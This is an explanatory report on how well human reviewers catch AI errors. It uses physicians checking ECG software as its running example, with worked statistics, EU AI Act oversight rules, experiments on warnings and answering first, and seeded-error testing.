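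There is even less evidence for choosing reviewers by their propensity to trust, which is their general readiness to trust others or machines. Shirase found that it strongly predicted people's initial trust in an X-ray screening aid, but trust only partly predicts what people do. If propensity correlated at 0.5 with trust, trust correlated at 0.4 with reliance, and propensity affected reliance only through trust, then propensity would correlate at only about 0.2 with reliance. It would account for 4% of the differences in reliance between people. A general readiness to follow advice also does little to predict how well someone spots wrong advice.

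Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues found that women accepted 88% of the software's flags and men 82% (p = 0.037). A hospital shouldn't read much into this difference either, because it is one of several comparisons and nobody knows which of the rejected flags were wrong.

Testing people on the review task itself should work better than selecting them by any of these traits. Suppose again that true catch rates have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and that a hospital keeps the better-scoring half of its reviewers.

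| Basis for selection | Correlation with true catch rate | Gain in average catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| A questionnaire | 0.2 (assumed) | 1.6 points |
| A test with five errors | 0.42 | 3.3 points |
| A test with 50 errors | 0.82 | 6.6 points |

Even a short test beats the questionnaire in this example, and a long one gains about four times as much. The test would have to include correct printouts too, or the hospital would select people who object to everything. It would also have to run on more than one day, since a physician who catches seven errors on a quiet day may catch three on a busy one.

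The evidence doesn't justify choosing reviewers by seniority, enthusiasm for AI or general trustfulness. Choosing them by tested performance makes more sense, but 6.6 points is a modest gain for a 50-error test that excludes half the staff. The gain would be even smaller if true catch rates vary less than the example assumes.

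## What variable reliance does to the share of errors caught

A reviewer's catch rate changes with the difficulty of the case, the deadline and what the software has recently got right or wrong, even if the reviewer does well on a long test. A hospital that plans with averages can therefore underestimate how many errors get through. For example, if its software misreads 4% of tracings and physicians catch half of the misreadings on average, it would expect 2% of tracings to end up wrong. The true figure can be much higher, even if both averages are correct.

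### When errors fall where reviewers are weakest

The table below uses invented figures for 10,000 tracings, half of them easy to read and half hard.

| | Tracings | Software's error rate | Errors | Catch rate | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 5,000 | 1% | 50 | 80% | 40 | 10 |
| Hard | 5,000 | 7% | 350 | 20% | 70 | 280 |
| All | 10,000 | 4% | 400 | 50% on average | 110 | 290 |

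Physicians catch 110 of the 400 errors, or 27.5%, and miss 290. Using the averages, we would expect them to miss only 200, because the 50% figure gives easy and hard tracings equal weight, although seven out of eight errors are on the hard ones. A hospital could make this mistake by seeding errors evenly among easy and hard tracings and taking the average result as its catch rate.

In general, let *e* be the software's error rate on a kind of case and *p* the catch rate for that kind. Then

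share of cases left wrong = mean of *e*(1 − *p*) = mean *e* × (1 − mean *p*) − covariance of *e* and *p*

The covariance shows whether two quantities rise and fall together. It is the average of the products of each pair's distances from their means, which here is [(−0.03 × 0.3) + (0.03 × −0.3)] ÷ 2, or −0.009. Subtracting this negative number adds 0.009, or 90 tracings in 10,000, which accounts for the gap between 200 and 290.

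A varying catch rate raises the total number of missed errors only if the rate is lower where errors are more common. Suppose a physician catches 80% of errors in the morning and 20% in the afternoon, and the software errs equally often all day. Out of 400 errors, the physician will miss 200, the same number as with a steady 50% catch rate, though 160 of them will be in the afternoon. Variation can also lower the total. For example, the physicians in the table would miss only 110 errors if they caught 80% of those on hard tracings and 20% of those on easy ones.

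The low-prevalence effect can help in this way, because people catch a larger share of errors when errors are common. The imaginary reviewer described earlier caught 10% of errors when 1% of output was wrong, and 46% when 10% was wrong. If 10,000 cases are split evenly between the two settings, the average error rate and average catch rate give an estimate of 396 missed errors, but this reviewer misses only 315. However, the reviewer has to know how often the software errs. If an update raises the error rate from 1% to 10% and the reviewer carries on as before, they will still miss 90% of the errors, so ten times as many will get through.

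How much human and AI errors overlap depends on the task. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, the majority answer among unaided people was correct on about half of all questions, but on fewer than three in ten of the questions the model got wrong.

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) asked people and GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, to estimate the probability that statements were true. People's unaided estimates correlated more weakly with the model's, at 0.20 for false statements and 0.13 for true ones. People can correct more of an AI's errors when they make mistakes on different cases than the AI does.

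This concern predates current AI. In *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2002) modelled how people use a computer aid to search X-ray films for cancer. They focused on whether the person and the aid tend to fail on the same films, a question that most methods for assessing human reliability left out.

### Why a second reviewer adds less than expected

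A hospital might add a second physician to catch more errors. If each physician misses half of the errors and their misses are unrelated, both will miss 25% of them. But the conditions that make one physician careless or unsure often affect the other too, which raises the share that both miss.

Suppose both physicians have a catch rate of 80% under good conditions and 20% under bad ones, each of which applies to half of the errors. They share the conditions but otherwise err independently. Under good conditions both miss 4% of errors, and under bad conditions both miss 64%, so on average both miss 34%. The general formula is

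chance that both miss = (1 − mean *p*)² + variance of *p*

where the variance is the average squared distance from the mean, here 0.3², or 0.09.

The formula comes from software engineering, where several teams sometimes write the same program separately in the hope that the versions won't fail together. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) analysed why they may fail together anyway. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* explains that some inputs are harder than others, so even separately written versions tend to fail on the same hard inputs. The more the difficulty varies, the less a second version helps.

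In Beck and colleagues' emissions experiment, workers caught 82% and 77% of two kinds of error, and 31% of errors that required knowledge of the reporting rules. If the three kinds were equally common, one worker would miss 37% of errors on average. Two workers would both miss 13% if their misses were unrelated, but this rises to 19% because both tend to miss the same kind of error. About 85% of the errors they both missed would require knowledge of the rules, and a third or fourth worker with the same gap in knowledge would catch few of them.

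Two physicians can share several conditions:

- They see the same printout, so the same wrong answer can mislead both.
- They face the same deadline when the waiting room is full.
- They have seen the same long run of correct printouts, and both may have begun to check less.
- They look at the same tracing, and a faint signal is hard for both to see.

In the 10,000-tracing example, a second physician with the same catch rates would reduce the number of missed errors from 290 to 226. That physician would catch 64 of the 290 errors the first one missed, or 22%, whereas a calculation from the averages would have given 50%.

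Having a colleague can also change how carefully each person works. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes this risk in the oversight of a hiring system. Two people were formally responsible for overseeing it, so each might have left the checking to the other. If two reviewers' catch rates each fall from 50% to 30% for this reason, both will miss 49% of errors even if their misses are unrelated, which is almost the same as the 50% that one careful reviewer would miss alone.

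A second reviewer adds more when their strengths differ from the first reviewer's. For two different reviewers, the covariance of their catch rates replaces the variance in the formula. If the second physician caught 80% of errors where the first caught 20%, and 20% where the first caught 80%, both would miss only 16% of errors. A hospital might get closer to this by pairing people with different training than by adding a colleague from the same shift.

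### Correct answers that reviewers overturn

Reviewers also overturn correct output, which creates new errors. The table below uses the same 10,000 tracings. It assumes that each physician wrongly objects to 1% of the 9,600 correct printouts, that physicians who object to a wrong printout always enter the right reading, and that two physicians' wrong objections are unrelated. In the last column, a missed error counts as five times as bad as an overturned correct printout.

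| Review | Errors caught | Correct printouts overturned | Wrong readings left | Weighted harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 400 | 2,000 |
| One physician | 110 | 96 | 386 | 1,546 |
| Two, either can overturn | 174 | 191 | 417 | 1,321 |
| Two, both must object | 46 | 1 | 355 | 1,771 |

One physician corrects 110 errors but creates 96 new ones, so review reduces the total by only 14. If the physician wrongly objected to 1.2% of correct printouts instead of 1%, the record would contain more errors than with no review. Allowing a second physician to overturn printouts increases the total, but it is still the best arrangement if missing an error is five times as bad as creating one, as it might be when the error is a missed heart attack.

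The same reviewers can help or harm, depending on who has the power to overturn an answer and how serious each kind of mistake is.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, makes human oversight a legal requirement for systems it classes as high-risk. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, current as of 27 July 2026, these systems must have a design that lets people oversee them effectively. Providers, the companies that develop the systems, must enable overseers to:

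- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for malfunctions;
- "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard or override its output, or decide not to use it at all;
- interrupt the system or bring it safely to a stop.

The second item names automation bias explicitly. None of the five sets a minimum catch rate.

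Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the AI Omnibus, an amending law that came into force six days earlier, delayed it. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives new dates of December 2027 for uses listed in the Act's Annex III and August 2028 for those under Annex I, which covers AI in products that already have EU safety rules. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) notes that Annex III includes AI for employment, education and credit assessment. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the new schedule covers the part of the Act containing Article 14. ECG software is a medical product, so the August 2028 date would probably apply to it.

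The main criticism is that awareness of automation bias may not lead people to detect more errors. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, warn that providers may treat the awareness requirement as a duty to print a notice. They argue that Article 14 also demands *effective* oversight, so if awareness is not enough, providers should have to adopt measures that research supports.

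Students in the early flight experiment followed most of the aid's wrong instructions despite a warning that it could err, which is a reason to doubt that a notice is enough. Every group received the warning, so it may still have helped a little. But like a new heading on every printout, a general warning may just lead physicians to object more often to right and wrong answers alike.

The duty may also fall on the wrong organisation. A provider controls the screen and the instructions, but the employer that uses the system controls workload, staffing and deadlines. Article 26 of the Act separately requires employers to assign overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but doesn't mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that courts could read the two articles together and hold employers responsible too.

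Enforcing the requirement would be hard, because nobody can tell from a single bad decision whether automation bias caused it. Expert witnesses could look for signs of it, such as approvals that came too quickly. In some cases, people will also disagree about whether the AI was wrong, and then nobody can calculate the share of errors caught. For example, a provider might call its hiring system fair if it selects women at at least 80% of the rate for men. A system that picks three of ten women and four of ten men falls short, at 75%, but the employer may still think the selection is fair.

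A provider could also comply by having its system mark all its output as uncertain, so that nobody could accuse overseers of trusting it too much. Overseers would then reject more correct output, which would harm the employer and the people the decisions affect.

Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. An organisation may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Since either person can block the match, this resembles the third row of the table above. Wrongly rejecting some true matches may be acceptable if it helps avoid accusing the wrong person. But both people may be comparing the same blurred photograph with the same suggested face, so they are likely to share some mistakes. Lawmakers can waive the rule, in EU or national law, for policing, migration, border control and asylum where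 they consider two checks disproportionate.

European data protection law comes closer to addressing how much people actually rely on a system. It restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the EU's highest court looked at whether a lender's decision depended decisively on an automated score, even if a person formally had the final say. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that an organisation could satisfy the AI Act's oversight rules and still make automated decisions in this sense.

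### What recent expert guidance says

The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), treats automation bias as a risk to human autonomy. It finds that evidence of the bias in work with generative AI has grown since January 2025, and that its strength and persistence seem to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. This fits the experiments in earlier sections, though some details need correction.

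Bengio and colleagues' main example is an experiment by Beck and colleagues with 2,784 workers. Workers corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes when correction took extra effort, as Bengio and colleagues report, but they also rejected fewer correct suggestions. Bengio and colleagues also state, citing other research, that early interactions with a system strongly shape later behaviour, but Beck and colleagues found no such effect.

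In one study, clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI had reportedly dropped by 6% three months after AI support arrived. If AI use erodes skill in this way, it will lower catch rates for everyone who uses the same system, so a second reviewer from the same department will be little help. However, research on such effects is reportedly at an early stage.

Bengio and colleagues recommend layers of independent safeguards for managing AI risks in general, so that one can prevent harm when another fails. The formula for two reviewers shows how much this protection depends on the safeguards being independent.

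Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, so appointing a reviewer is not enough. In their account, an overseer must have the right information, notice the signs of a problem and interpret them correctly. The overseer also needs the authority, skill and willingness to intervene, and a workable way to do so.

If each of these five conditions held for 80% of errors, independently of the others, the overseer would correct only 33% of errors. If one of the conditions always held and the other four stayed at 80%, the overseer would correct 41%. A warning about automation bias might at best help people notice or interpret the signs, but it would not help a physician who has no time to call a cardiologist.

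The framework also separates three layers of oversight. In a hospital, a radiologist would correct individual reports in real time, a system designer would watch for declining performance across many cases, and a compliance officer would enforce the rules. The designer could discover that errors cluster on hard cases, which a radiologist who sees one patient at a time might never notice. But a designer who counts only the errors that radiologists report will not see the ones they overlook.

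The framework grew out of a research seminar in 2025. Gaube and colleagues tried a template based on it in four fields, including air traffic control and automated insulin delivery, and found that the template showed where responsibilities were unclear. They did not measure whether it reduces the number of missed errors.

### The case for imperfect review

At a catch rate of 27.5%, the physician in the example keeps 110 of the 400 wrong readings from reaching the record unchanged. That can be well worth the physician's time if the physician makes few correct readings worse, especially when the errors are dangerous. The physician misses the other 290 errors, but removing the physician would leave all 400.

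Imperfect review is also more useful against errors that recur. Suppose an update makes the software misread one type of pacemaker, and physicians have a 20% chance of catching each misreading. After ten such patients, there is an 89% chance that someone has caught at least one misreading, if the physicians' misses are unrelated. If the hospital then reports the fault and the vendor repairs it, that catch prevents many later errors. But people have to recognise the pattern. In Schlicker and colleagues' heart-sound experiment, few participants mentioned unprompted that the system had got worse.

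Review may also deter carelessness. A vendor that knows physicians will check its software has a reason to test it properly, and so does a manager who has to sign off on its results. This effect seems likely, but catch-rate experiments don't measure it.

Finally, review makes someone responsible. A patient with a wrong diagnosis can ask a named physician to explain it, but getting an explanation from a chain of software suppliers is harder. Gaube and colleagues agree that oversight needs clearly assigned roles, but they warn that it can create an illusion of control when people are responsible for harm they can't prevent. The reviewer can then be unfairly blamed for decisions made by designers or managers. This argument for review is strongest when the physician has enough time and authority to disagree with the software.

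Laux and Ruschemeier suggest another reason lawmakers might accept imperfect review. The AI Act names automation bias but no other bias, which may mean that lawmakers prefer mistakes people make on their own to mistakes people make by deferring to a machine. Someone with that preference could want a person to decide even if the result is slightly less accurate.

### When to automate and when to assist

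An organisation can review some of an AI's answers and leave the rest unreviewed. Agarwal and colleagues (updated August 2026) looked for the best way to divide work between people and an AI. They used a database of statements from Wikipedia, about 65% of which were true. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each statement was true, and the researchers adjusted these estimates so that, for example, about 70% of the statements given a probability of 70% were true.

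In the first stage, 1,501 people in the United States each judged whether 30 statements were true, with the AI's probability on the screen. They could search the web, and they earned 35 cents for each correct answer plus a chance of winning $20. The researchers estimated how often people were right at each probability and compared this with how often they would have been right by following the AI. At a probability of 80%, for example, following the AI means answering "true" and being right 80% of the time.

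When the AI was unsure, people were more accurate than it was. When the AI gave a probability of 50%, they were right 62% of the time. But when the probability was below 33% or above 69%, they did worse than if they had followed the AI. They also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it was completely unsure.

A second group of people then judged statements under several arrangements. The table compares the results with the accuracy of the AI alone.

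| Who decides | Correct |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's probability | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| The AI alone | 73.3% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people without its probability | 74.7% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people with its probability | 74.9% |

The last arrangement beat the AI alone by 1.6 percentage points (p < 0.001), but almost all of the benefit came from giving people the right cases. Showing them the AI's probability on those cases added only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.44). When people had to decide every case, seeing the probability added about 3.5 points.

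This experiment complicates the idea that people mainly rely on AI too much. Participants who decided every case with the AI's help did slightly worse than the AI alone, so they must have overturned more of its correct answers than wrong ones. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this mostly to overconfidence. In the first stage, 16% of the statements that participants called definitely true were false. In the researchers' model, removing this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while getting people to weight the AI's probability correctly would raise it by only 0.1.

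The earlier chest X-ray study, which two of the same researchers worked on, found the opposite pattern. Radiologists underrated the AI's evidence rather than overrating their own. The researchers suggest that professionals may know their own abilities better but be more suspicious of outside advice, though differences between the tasks could also explain the contrast.

The best split between automation and human review will also change as AI improves. Using people's responses from 2024, Agarwal and colleagues predicted the effect of replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading OpenAI model in mid-2026, with access to web search. The share of statements worth giving to people would fall from 45.5% to 13.9%. Sol alone was right on 86.4% of statements, and the best division of work between Sol and people would raise accuracy to 86.7%. If people decided every case after seeing Sol's probability,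 accuracy would be 83.0%.

Even that small gain from human review may be overstated. The researchers inspected 20 of the cases in which Sol disagreed with the database and found that in 12 the database was wrong or the statement was ambiguous.

If the software could tell which of the 10,000 tracings were easy, the hospital could apply the same principle by accepting its answers on those and having a physician review only the hard ones. The number of wrong readings would fall from 386 to about 377, because the physician's reviews of easy tracings introduced slightly more errors than they corrected. The physician would also have half as many tracings to review. If the extra time raised the catch rate on hard tracings from 20% to 40%, about 307 wrong readings would remain.

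A hospital couldn't simply copy the thresholds from the fact-checking experiment, though. The researchers chose them by counting false positives and false negatives as equally bad, so the AI automatically marks a statement as false when it has a 30% chance of being true. Applied to ECGs, the same rule would clear patients who had a 30% chance of a heart attack. The method allows for other goals, but the hospital would need its own data to find the right thresholds.

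It would also need to know that the software's confidence was accurate and stayed that way. On Xu and colleagues' deception transcripts, for example, the model's confidence would not have helped choose which cases to send to people. And if an update made the ECG software give wrong readings with high confidence, the new errors would be in tracings that no physician was reviewing.

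## Which measures make human review steadier, and how to test it

A hospital that keeps physicians reviewing the software's readings can try to improve their review. The bonus Beck and colleagues offered had no meaningful effect, and Anthropic's automatic check replaces most human approvals. Researchers have also tested measures that leave the decision with the reviewer, such as warnings, explanations and training.

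A measure could raise the average catch rate, make it vary less, or both. The physician in the earlier example catches 80% of errors in the morning and 20% in the afternoon, with errors equally common all day. Suppose one measure raises both figures by ten points, and another makes the physician catch 50% all day. A physician working alone would miss 40% of errors with the first measure and 50% with the second, the same as before. If two physicians with the same morning and afternoon catch rates reviewed every case, and otherwise erred independently, the share of errors they both missed would fall from 34% to 25% under either measure. A steadier catch rate helps most in a hospital that relies on a second reviewer, or whose software errs most when reviewers catch the fewest errors.

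### Warning people that the AI can be wrong

A warning is meant to make reviewers compare the AI's answer with the evidence before they accept it. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested this in three experiments. Participants diagnosed an invented disease by judging whether a tissue sample contained mostly dark or mostly light cells. They saw an AI's recommendation for the first 60 samples and worked alone on the last 25. The AI was wrong on ten of the 60, always on samples with the same 60-to-40 mix of colours.

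In the first experiment, some participants read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, some read that 80% were correct, and the rest read neither. In the other two experiments, the warning was only that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The table shows how often participants correctly classified the kind of sample that the AI got wrong.

| Experiment | Information given | With the AI's wrong advice | After the AI was switched off |
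|---|---|---|---|
| First (175 students) | "20% wrong" | 87% | 93% |
| | "80% correct" | 80% | 87% |
| | None | 71% | 81% |
| Second (198 people online) | General warning | 83% | 86.5% |
| | None | 70.5% | 72.5% |
| Third (243 people online) | General warning | 68% | 85% |
| | None | 65% | 76% |
| | General warning, but no AI at any point | 96% | 94% |

The benefit of the general warning is uncertain. It raised the catch rate by 12.5 percentage points in the second experiment, but by only three in the third, which was not a significant difference. Warned participants in the third experiment still did far worse than people who had never had the AI's help. After the AI was turned off, warned participants no longer differed significantly from that group, but unwarned participants did. However, the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other, so this is weak evidence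 that the warning stopped people from picking up the AI's habit.

Vicente and Matute recommend telling users how often an AI is wrong instead of how often it is right. That advice goes beyond their results, because the groups that read "20% wrong" and "80% correct" did not differ significantly. Not knowing the error rate also doesn't seem to have been the main problem. The students who received no information estimated that the AI was wrong 22% of the time, close to the true 17%, and they still followed its wrong advice most often.

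Warnings did no visible harm on samples where the AI was right, but this task could hardly have revealed any. People did well without help, so even a warning that made them ignore the AI completely would have done little harm. The accuracy of physicians who often misread tracings could fall much more if a warning led them to discount correct printouts.

A warning can also increase checking without improving decisions. In *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023), 93 people, mostly students, used a hiring dashboard to choose the best five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. The dashboard misjudged three applicants for each job. For the first job, participants who had read a warning about errors opened an average of 15.2 pages of detailed information, compared with 8.3 for those who had not. They chose an average of 4.39 suitable applicants out of five, compared with 4.10,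 and the difference was not significant for either job. The warned participants still rated their own decisions more highly than the others did.

Scores were close to the maximum in every group, which left little room for improvement. Still, if a hospital's physicians opened more records after a warning, that would not by itself show that they were catching more errors. Kupfer and colleagues reminded a third group that they were legally responsible for the decision and would have to justify it. The reminder had no significant effect on how much participants checked or how well they chose.

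### Answering before seeing the advice

Another approach is to hide the AI's answer until the reviewer has recorded their own. The reviewer then has to look at the evidence and has their own answer to compare with the AI's. But reviewers who have committed to an answer might be reluctant to change it when the AI is right.

*Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) tested the idea with trainee teachers at a Chinese university. For each of 12 classroom scenarios, participants chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. An answer counted as correct only if both choices matched an expert panel's. The AI's recommendation matched the panel's answer in six scenarios and was misleading in the other six.

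| | Answered before seeing the advice | Saw the advice first |
|---|---|---|
| Correct after misleading advice | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| Copied the misleading advice in full | 25.8% | 46.8% |
| Correct after good advice | 65.2% | 66.2% |

The 16-point gain after misleading advice is large, and it held up when Yan included participants excluded from the main analysis for inattention or haste. Answering first did not clearly hurt performance when the advice was good, though the plausible range includes a loss of about ten points. Answering first seems to have protected people's own judgment without improving it. After misleading advice, participants who had answered first did about as well as a group that never saw the AI, while those who had seen the advice first did worse.

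In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) found the opposite. They asked 298 people to predict whether university students would graduate or drop out, based on their grades, family background and finances. An AI gave a prediction for each of 15 students and was wrong about four. Participants who answered before seeing the prediction had about 1.6 times the odds of ending up agreeing with a wrong one (p = 0.001). They also took longer, averaging 16.4 minutes compared with 13.8.

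The tasks may explain the difference. Yan's scenarios contained details that contradicted the misleading advice. For example, one described a quiet student who took notes and finished every task, and the AI treated the silence as a lack of engagement. Someone who had already noticed the note-taking could see the AI's mistake. By contrast, a student's grades and debts don't prove that a prediction is wrong, so people who had studied them and were still unsure may have welcomed a second opinion. The AI was also wrong in half of Yan's scenarios, which gave people more reason to doubt it.

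Other evidence is also mixed. Spillner and colleagues cite one experiment in which veterinary radiologists agreed with an AI less often if they had answered first, and another in which answering first reduced over-reliance. But in the heart-sound experiment by Schlicker and colleagues, participants who answered first did worse once the AI was getting everything wrong. A hospital can't assume that answering first will help its physicians, but it does produce a record of their first answers, which everyday work usually lacks.

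### Explaining the AI's answer

An explanation gives the reviewer something to check, but it can also make the AI look more competent than it is. *Unveiling the hidden layer*, by Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, looked for both effects. The researchers had 200 people judge whether 12 cars were worth more or less than $15,000, with advice from an AI they had manipulated to be right only half the time. About half the participants also saw which features of the car had most influenced the AI's answer.

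On average, participants gave up a correct answer for wrong advice (a harmful reversal) in one of the 12 cases and corrected a wrong answer in 0.6, so the AI did slightly more harm than good. People who found the AI transparent tended to think it more competent and to hold it more responsible for the outcome, and both beliefs were associated with more harmful reversals. But among people with similar beliefs about its competence and responsibility, those who found it more transparent made fewer such reversals. Matschak and colleagues conclude that explanations have two opposing effects on harmful reversals.

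But the researchers randomly assigned only the explanations, not the beliefs. Participants reported their beliefs after the task, so those who had often followed the AI may have called it competent for that reason. Comparing participants who saw explanations with those who didn't is more trustworthy. The published correlation between seeing explanations and making harmful reversals is 0.105, or about 0.3 extra reversals per person, which could be due to chance. The correlation with helpful corrections is only 0.039.

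The trial therefore doesn't settle whether explanations increase harmful reversals. Vicente and Matute cite a meta-analysis in which explanations had no significant effect on how well people performed with AI. That average effect may combine explanations that made an answer easier to check with others that only made it more convincing.

### Practice with errors, and tutorials

A hospital could let reviewers see the software fail instead of telling them that it can. Kupfer and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which people practised controlling an industrial process with an automated aid. Those who saw the aid fail during training relied on it less afterwards and checked it more.

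Such practice could do harm if it makes physicians more wary of the software's good advice as well as bad. A training session full of failures could lead them to underestimate what the software does well, as happened to the students in the kitchen experiment who saw the system's weaknesses first. Kupfer and colleagues did not test such practice, but they suggest building deliberate errors into the system during everyday work and telling users when they miss one, to keep reminding them that the system can be wrong.

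Tutorials can also address how people judge their own ability. People who overestimate it may reject good advice, and those who underestimate it may accept bad advice. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju gave some participants a tutorial between two sets of logic problems to correct these misjudgments. Liu reanalysed the data from 249 people. Among those who had misjudged their own performance at first, the average gap between their estimated and actual scores fell from 1.67 to 1.14 after the tutorial.

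The tutorial did not improve their accuracy after wrong advice. Its estimated effect, compared with no tutorial, was −1.4 percentage points, with a plausible range from −8.9 to 6.0. This makes sense, because you can know that you solve about two thirds of such problems without knowing which of the AI's answers are wrong. Liu examined the tutorial's effect only where the advice was wrong, so its effect where the advice was correct remains unclear.

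### Letting the AI withhold advice

Software could also withhold answers that are likely to be poor. The physician would then have fewer printouts to check and might take the remaining ones more seriously.

In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) studied how people respond to such a system. They had 455 people make eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card. The AI withheld its advice from some participants on two decisions in the middle of the session, and always advised the others. They then compared how often each group changed their answers to match the AI's on the last two decisions.

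The 115 people who considered themselves most expert accepted advice 53% of the time if the AI had sometimes withheld it and 38% if it had always given it. Everyone else accepted it 68% and 73% of the time, respectively, a difference that was not significant. The gap among self-rated experts arose mainly because those who always received advice became less willing to follow it. When their first answer was wrong, they accepted advice 57% of the time early in the session but 41% later. Among self-rated experts whose AI sometimes withheld advice, acceptance after a wrong first answer rose from 61% to 67%.

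Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this to the mental effort of weighing one recommendation after another. The self-rated experts reported less effort when the AI sometimes withheld advice, but in the researchers' analysis the lower effort accounted for only about two of the 15 percentage points.

The AI in this experiment never gave wrong advice, so the experiment didn't measure how well physicians catch errors. If the software made mistakes, the same physicians might accept more wrong printouts as well as more correct ones. The experimenters also chose at random when to withhold advice. Real software would withhold its most doubtful answers, so errors would be rarer among the remaining printouts. Because of the low-prevalence effect, physicians might then miss a larger share of those errors.

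### How few trials measured steadiness

Most of these trials compared averages over a whole session. Only Vicente and Matute's three experiments tracked how often people caught errors as the session went on, and their results differ. In the first experiment, unwarned students followed the AI's wrong advice significantly more often in the second half of the assisted samples, while students who had read the "20% wrong" warning stayed about equally cautious. In the second, neither group changed significantly. In the third, both groups that used the AI, warned and unwarned, became more likely to follow its wrong advice.

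Only one of the three experiments therefore suggests that a warning makes review steadier, and it covered just ten errors in a single short session. Wolczynski and colleagues also found steadier behaviour, but it was in accepting good advice. None of these trials followed the same people over several days or varied how busy they were. A hospital that adopts one of these measures may raise its average catch rate, but it has little reason to expect that tired or hurried physicians will do as well as fresh ones.

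### What a seeded-error test can show

A hospital can use seeded errors to test its own physicians. It takes old tracings with confirmed diagnoses, attaches wrong printouts to some, and mixes them into the day's work. It must reveal each seeded case as soon as the physician enters a reading, so that nobody acts on it.

If physicians catch 40 of 50 seeded errors, the best estimate of their catch rate is 80%, but with so few errors the 95% interval runs from about 67% to 89%. That interval reflects only chance and doesn't account for how the catch rate might change with other kinds of errors or at other times of day. In the emissions experiment, for example, workers caught most spelling errors but missed most errors that required knowledge of the reporting rules. A test with only spelling errors would have given a precise but badly misleading estimate of how well workers catch errors in general.

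Splitting the 50 errors into smaller groups doesn't solve this problem. Suppose physicians catch 22 of 25 early in their shifts and 18 of 25 late. The intervals are 70% to 96% and 52% to 86%, so the test can't show whether the physicians got worse. The hospital would need about 80 errors in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 60%.

### A test that varies the conditions

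A better test would vary several conditions at once:

- **Session length.** Half of the seeded errors appear in the first hour of a shift and half after the fourth.
- **Difficulty.** Half are on tracings that cardiologists find easy to read and half on hard ones.
- **Recent accuracy.** The errors come in pairs. The first follows a long run without a seeded error, and the second comes within the next ten printouts, when the physician has just learned of a mistake.

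These conditions produce eight combinations, so the hospital needs 160 errors to have 20 in each. Every error counts towards all three comparisons, which gives each comparison 80 errors on either side. If one printout in 50 is a seeded error and ten physicians each read 40 tracings a day, the test takes 20 working days. In practice it would take longer, because errors reviewed by the same physician are not fully independent and the hospital would therefore need more of them.

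For every seeded error, the hospital should also insert an old tracing with a correct printout and record how often physicians reject it. Liu likewise recommends reporting results for correct advice, because a measure can appear to help just by making people ignore the AI. A hospital that recorded only the catch rate would miss this, as it would miss the difference between reviewers A and B in the earlier example.

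The same design can test a measure such as answering first. Each physician would work with the measure in some weeks and without it in others, in random order, and the hospital would check whether the measure narrows the gap between early and late catch rates. About 160 errors are enough to detect a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 60% during a shift, but showing that a measure halves that fall takes about 2,400. At eight seeded errors a day, one hospital would need 300 working days, so several hospitals would probably have to run the test together. The need for so much data may be one reason so few researchers have measured steadiness.

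### Reviewers who recognise the test

*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) explains that many airports already insert false threats into live work, using software to project stored X-ray images of weapons and bombs onto images of passengers' bags. Many countries require this. Real threats are so rare that screeners would otherwise almost never see one. Airports also use the results to identify screeners who detect too few of the projected threats.

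Airports therefore use the same false threats for practice and for testing. But Riz à Porta and colleagues warn that the system could be less effective because the projected images sometimes look unrealistic, with visible flaws or an object in an implausible position.

It could also inflate the results. Suppose physicians recognise one in five seeded errors by an old date format and always reject those, but catch half of the others. Their measured catch rate would be 60%, although they would catch only 50% of real errors. Inserting correct printouts as well helps, because a physician who recognises a test case still doesn't know whether its printout is wrong. The hospital can also ask physicians afterwards to guess which cases were tests. If they guess much better than chance, it should redesign the cases.

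Even perfectly disguised seeded errors can change how people work, because they make errors more common. The imaginary reviewer from earlier, who adjusts optimally to the error rate, catches 10% of errors when 1% of output is wrong. If seeding raises the share of wrong output to 3%, the same reviewer catches 23%. That improvement would last if the hospital kept seeding errors permanently, but it would disappear if the hospital stopped after a month. Running the test at two seeding rates would show how much the seeding itself contributes.

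Finally, physicians may be more careful because they know someone is testing them. A hospital can hardly keep the tests secret from its staff for long, and staff might reasonably resent the attempt. It can tell them that test cases will appear during the year without saying when. It can then compare how long physicians spend on ordinary printouts, and how many they reject, in weeks with and without test cases. If they spend longer and reject more in the test weeks, their measured catch rate is probably higher than their catch rate during the rest of the year.
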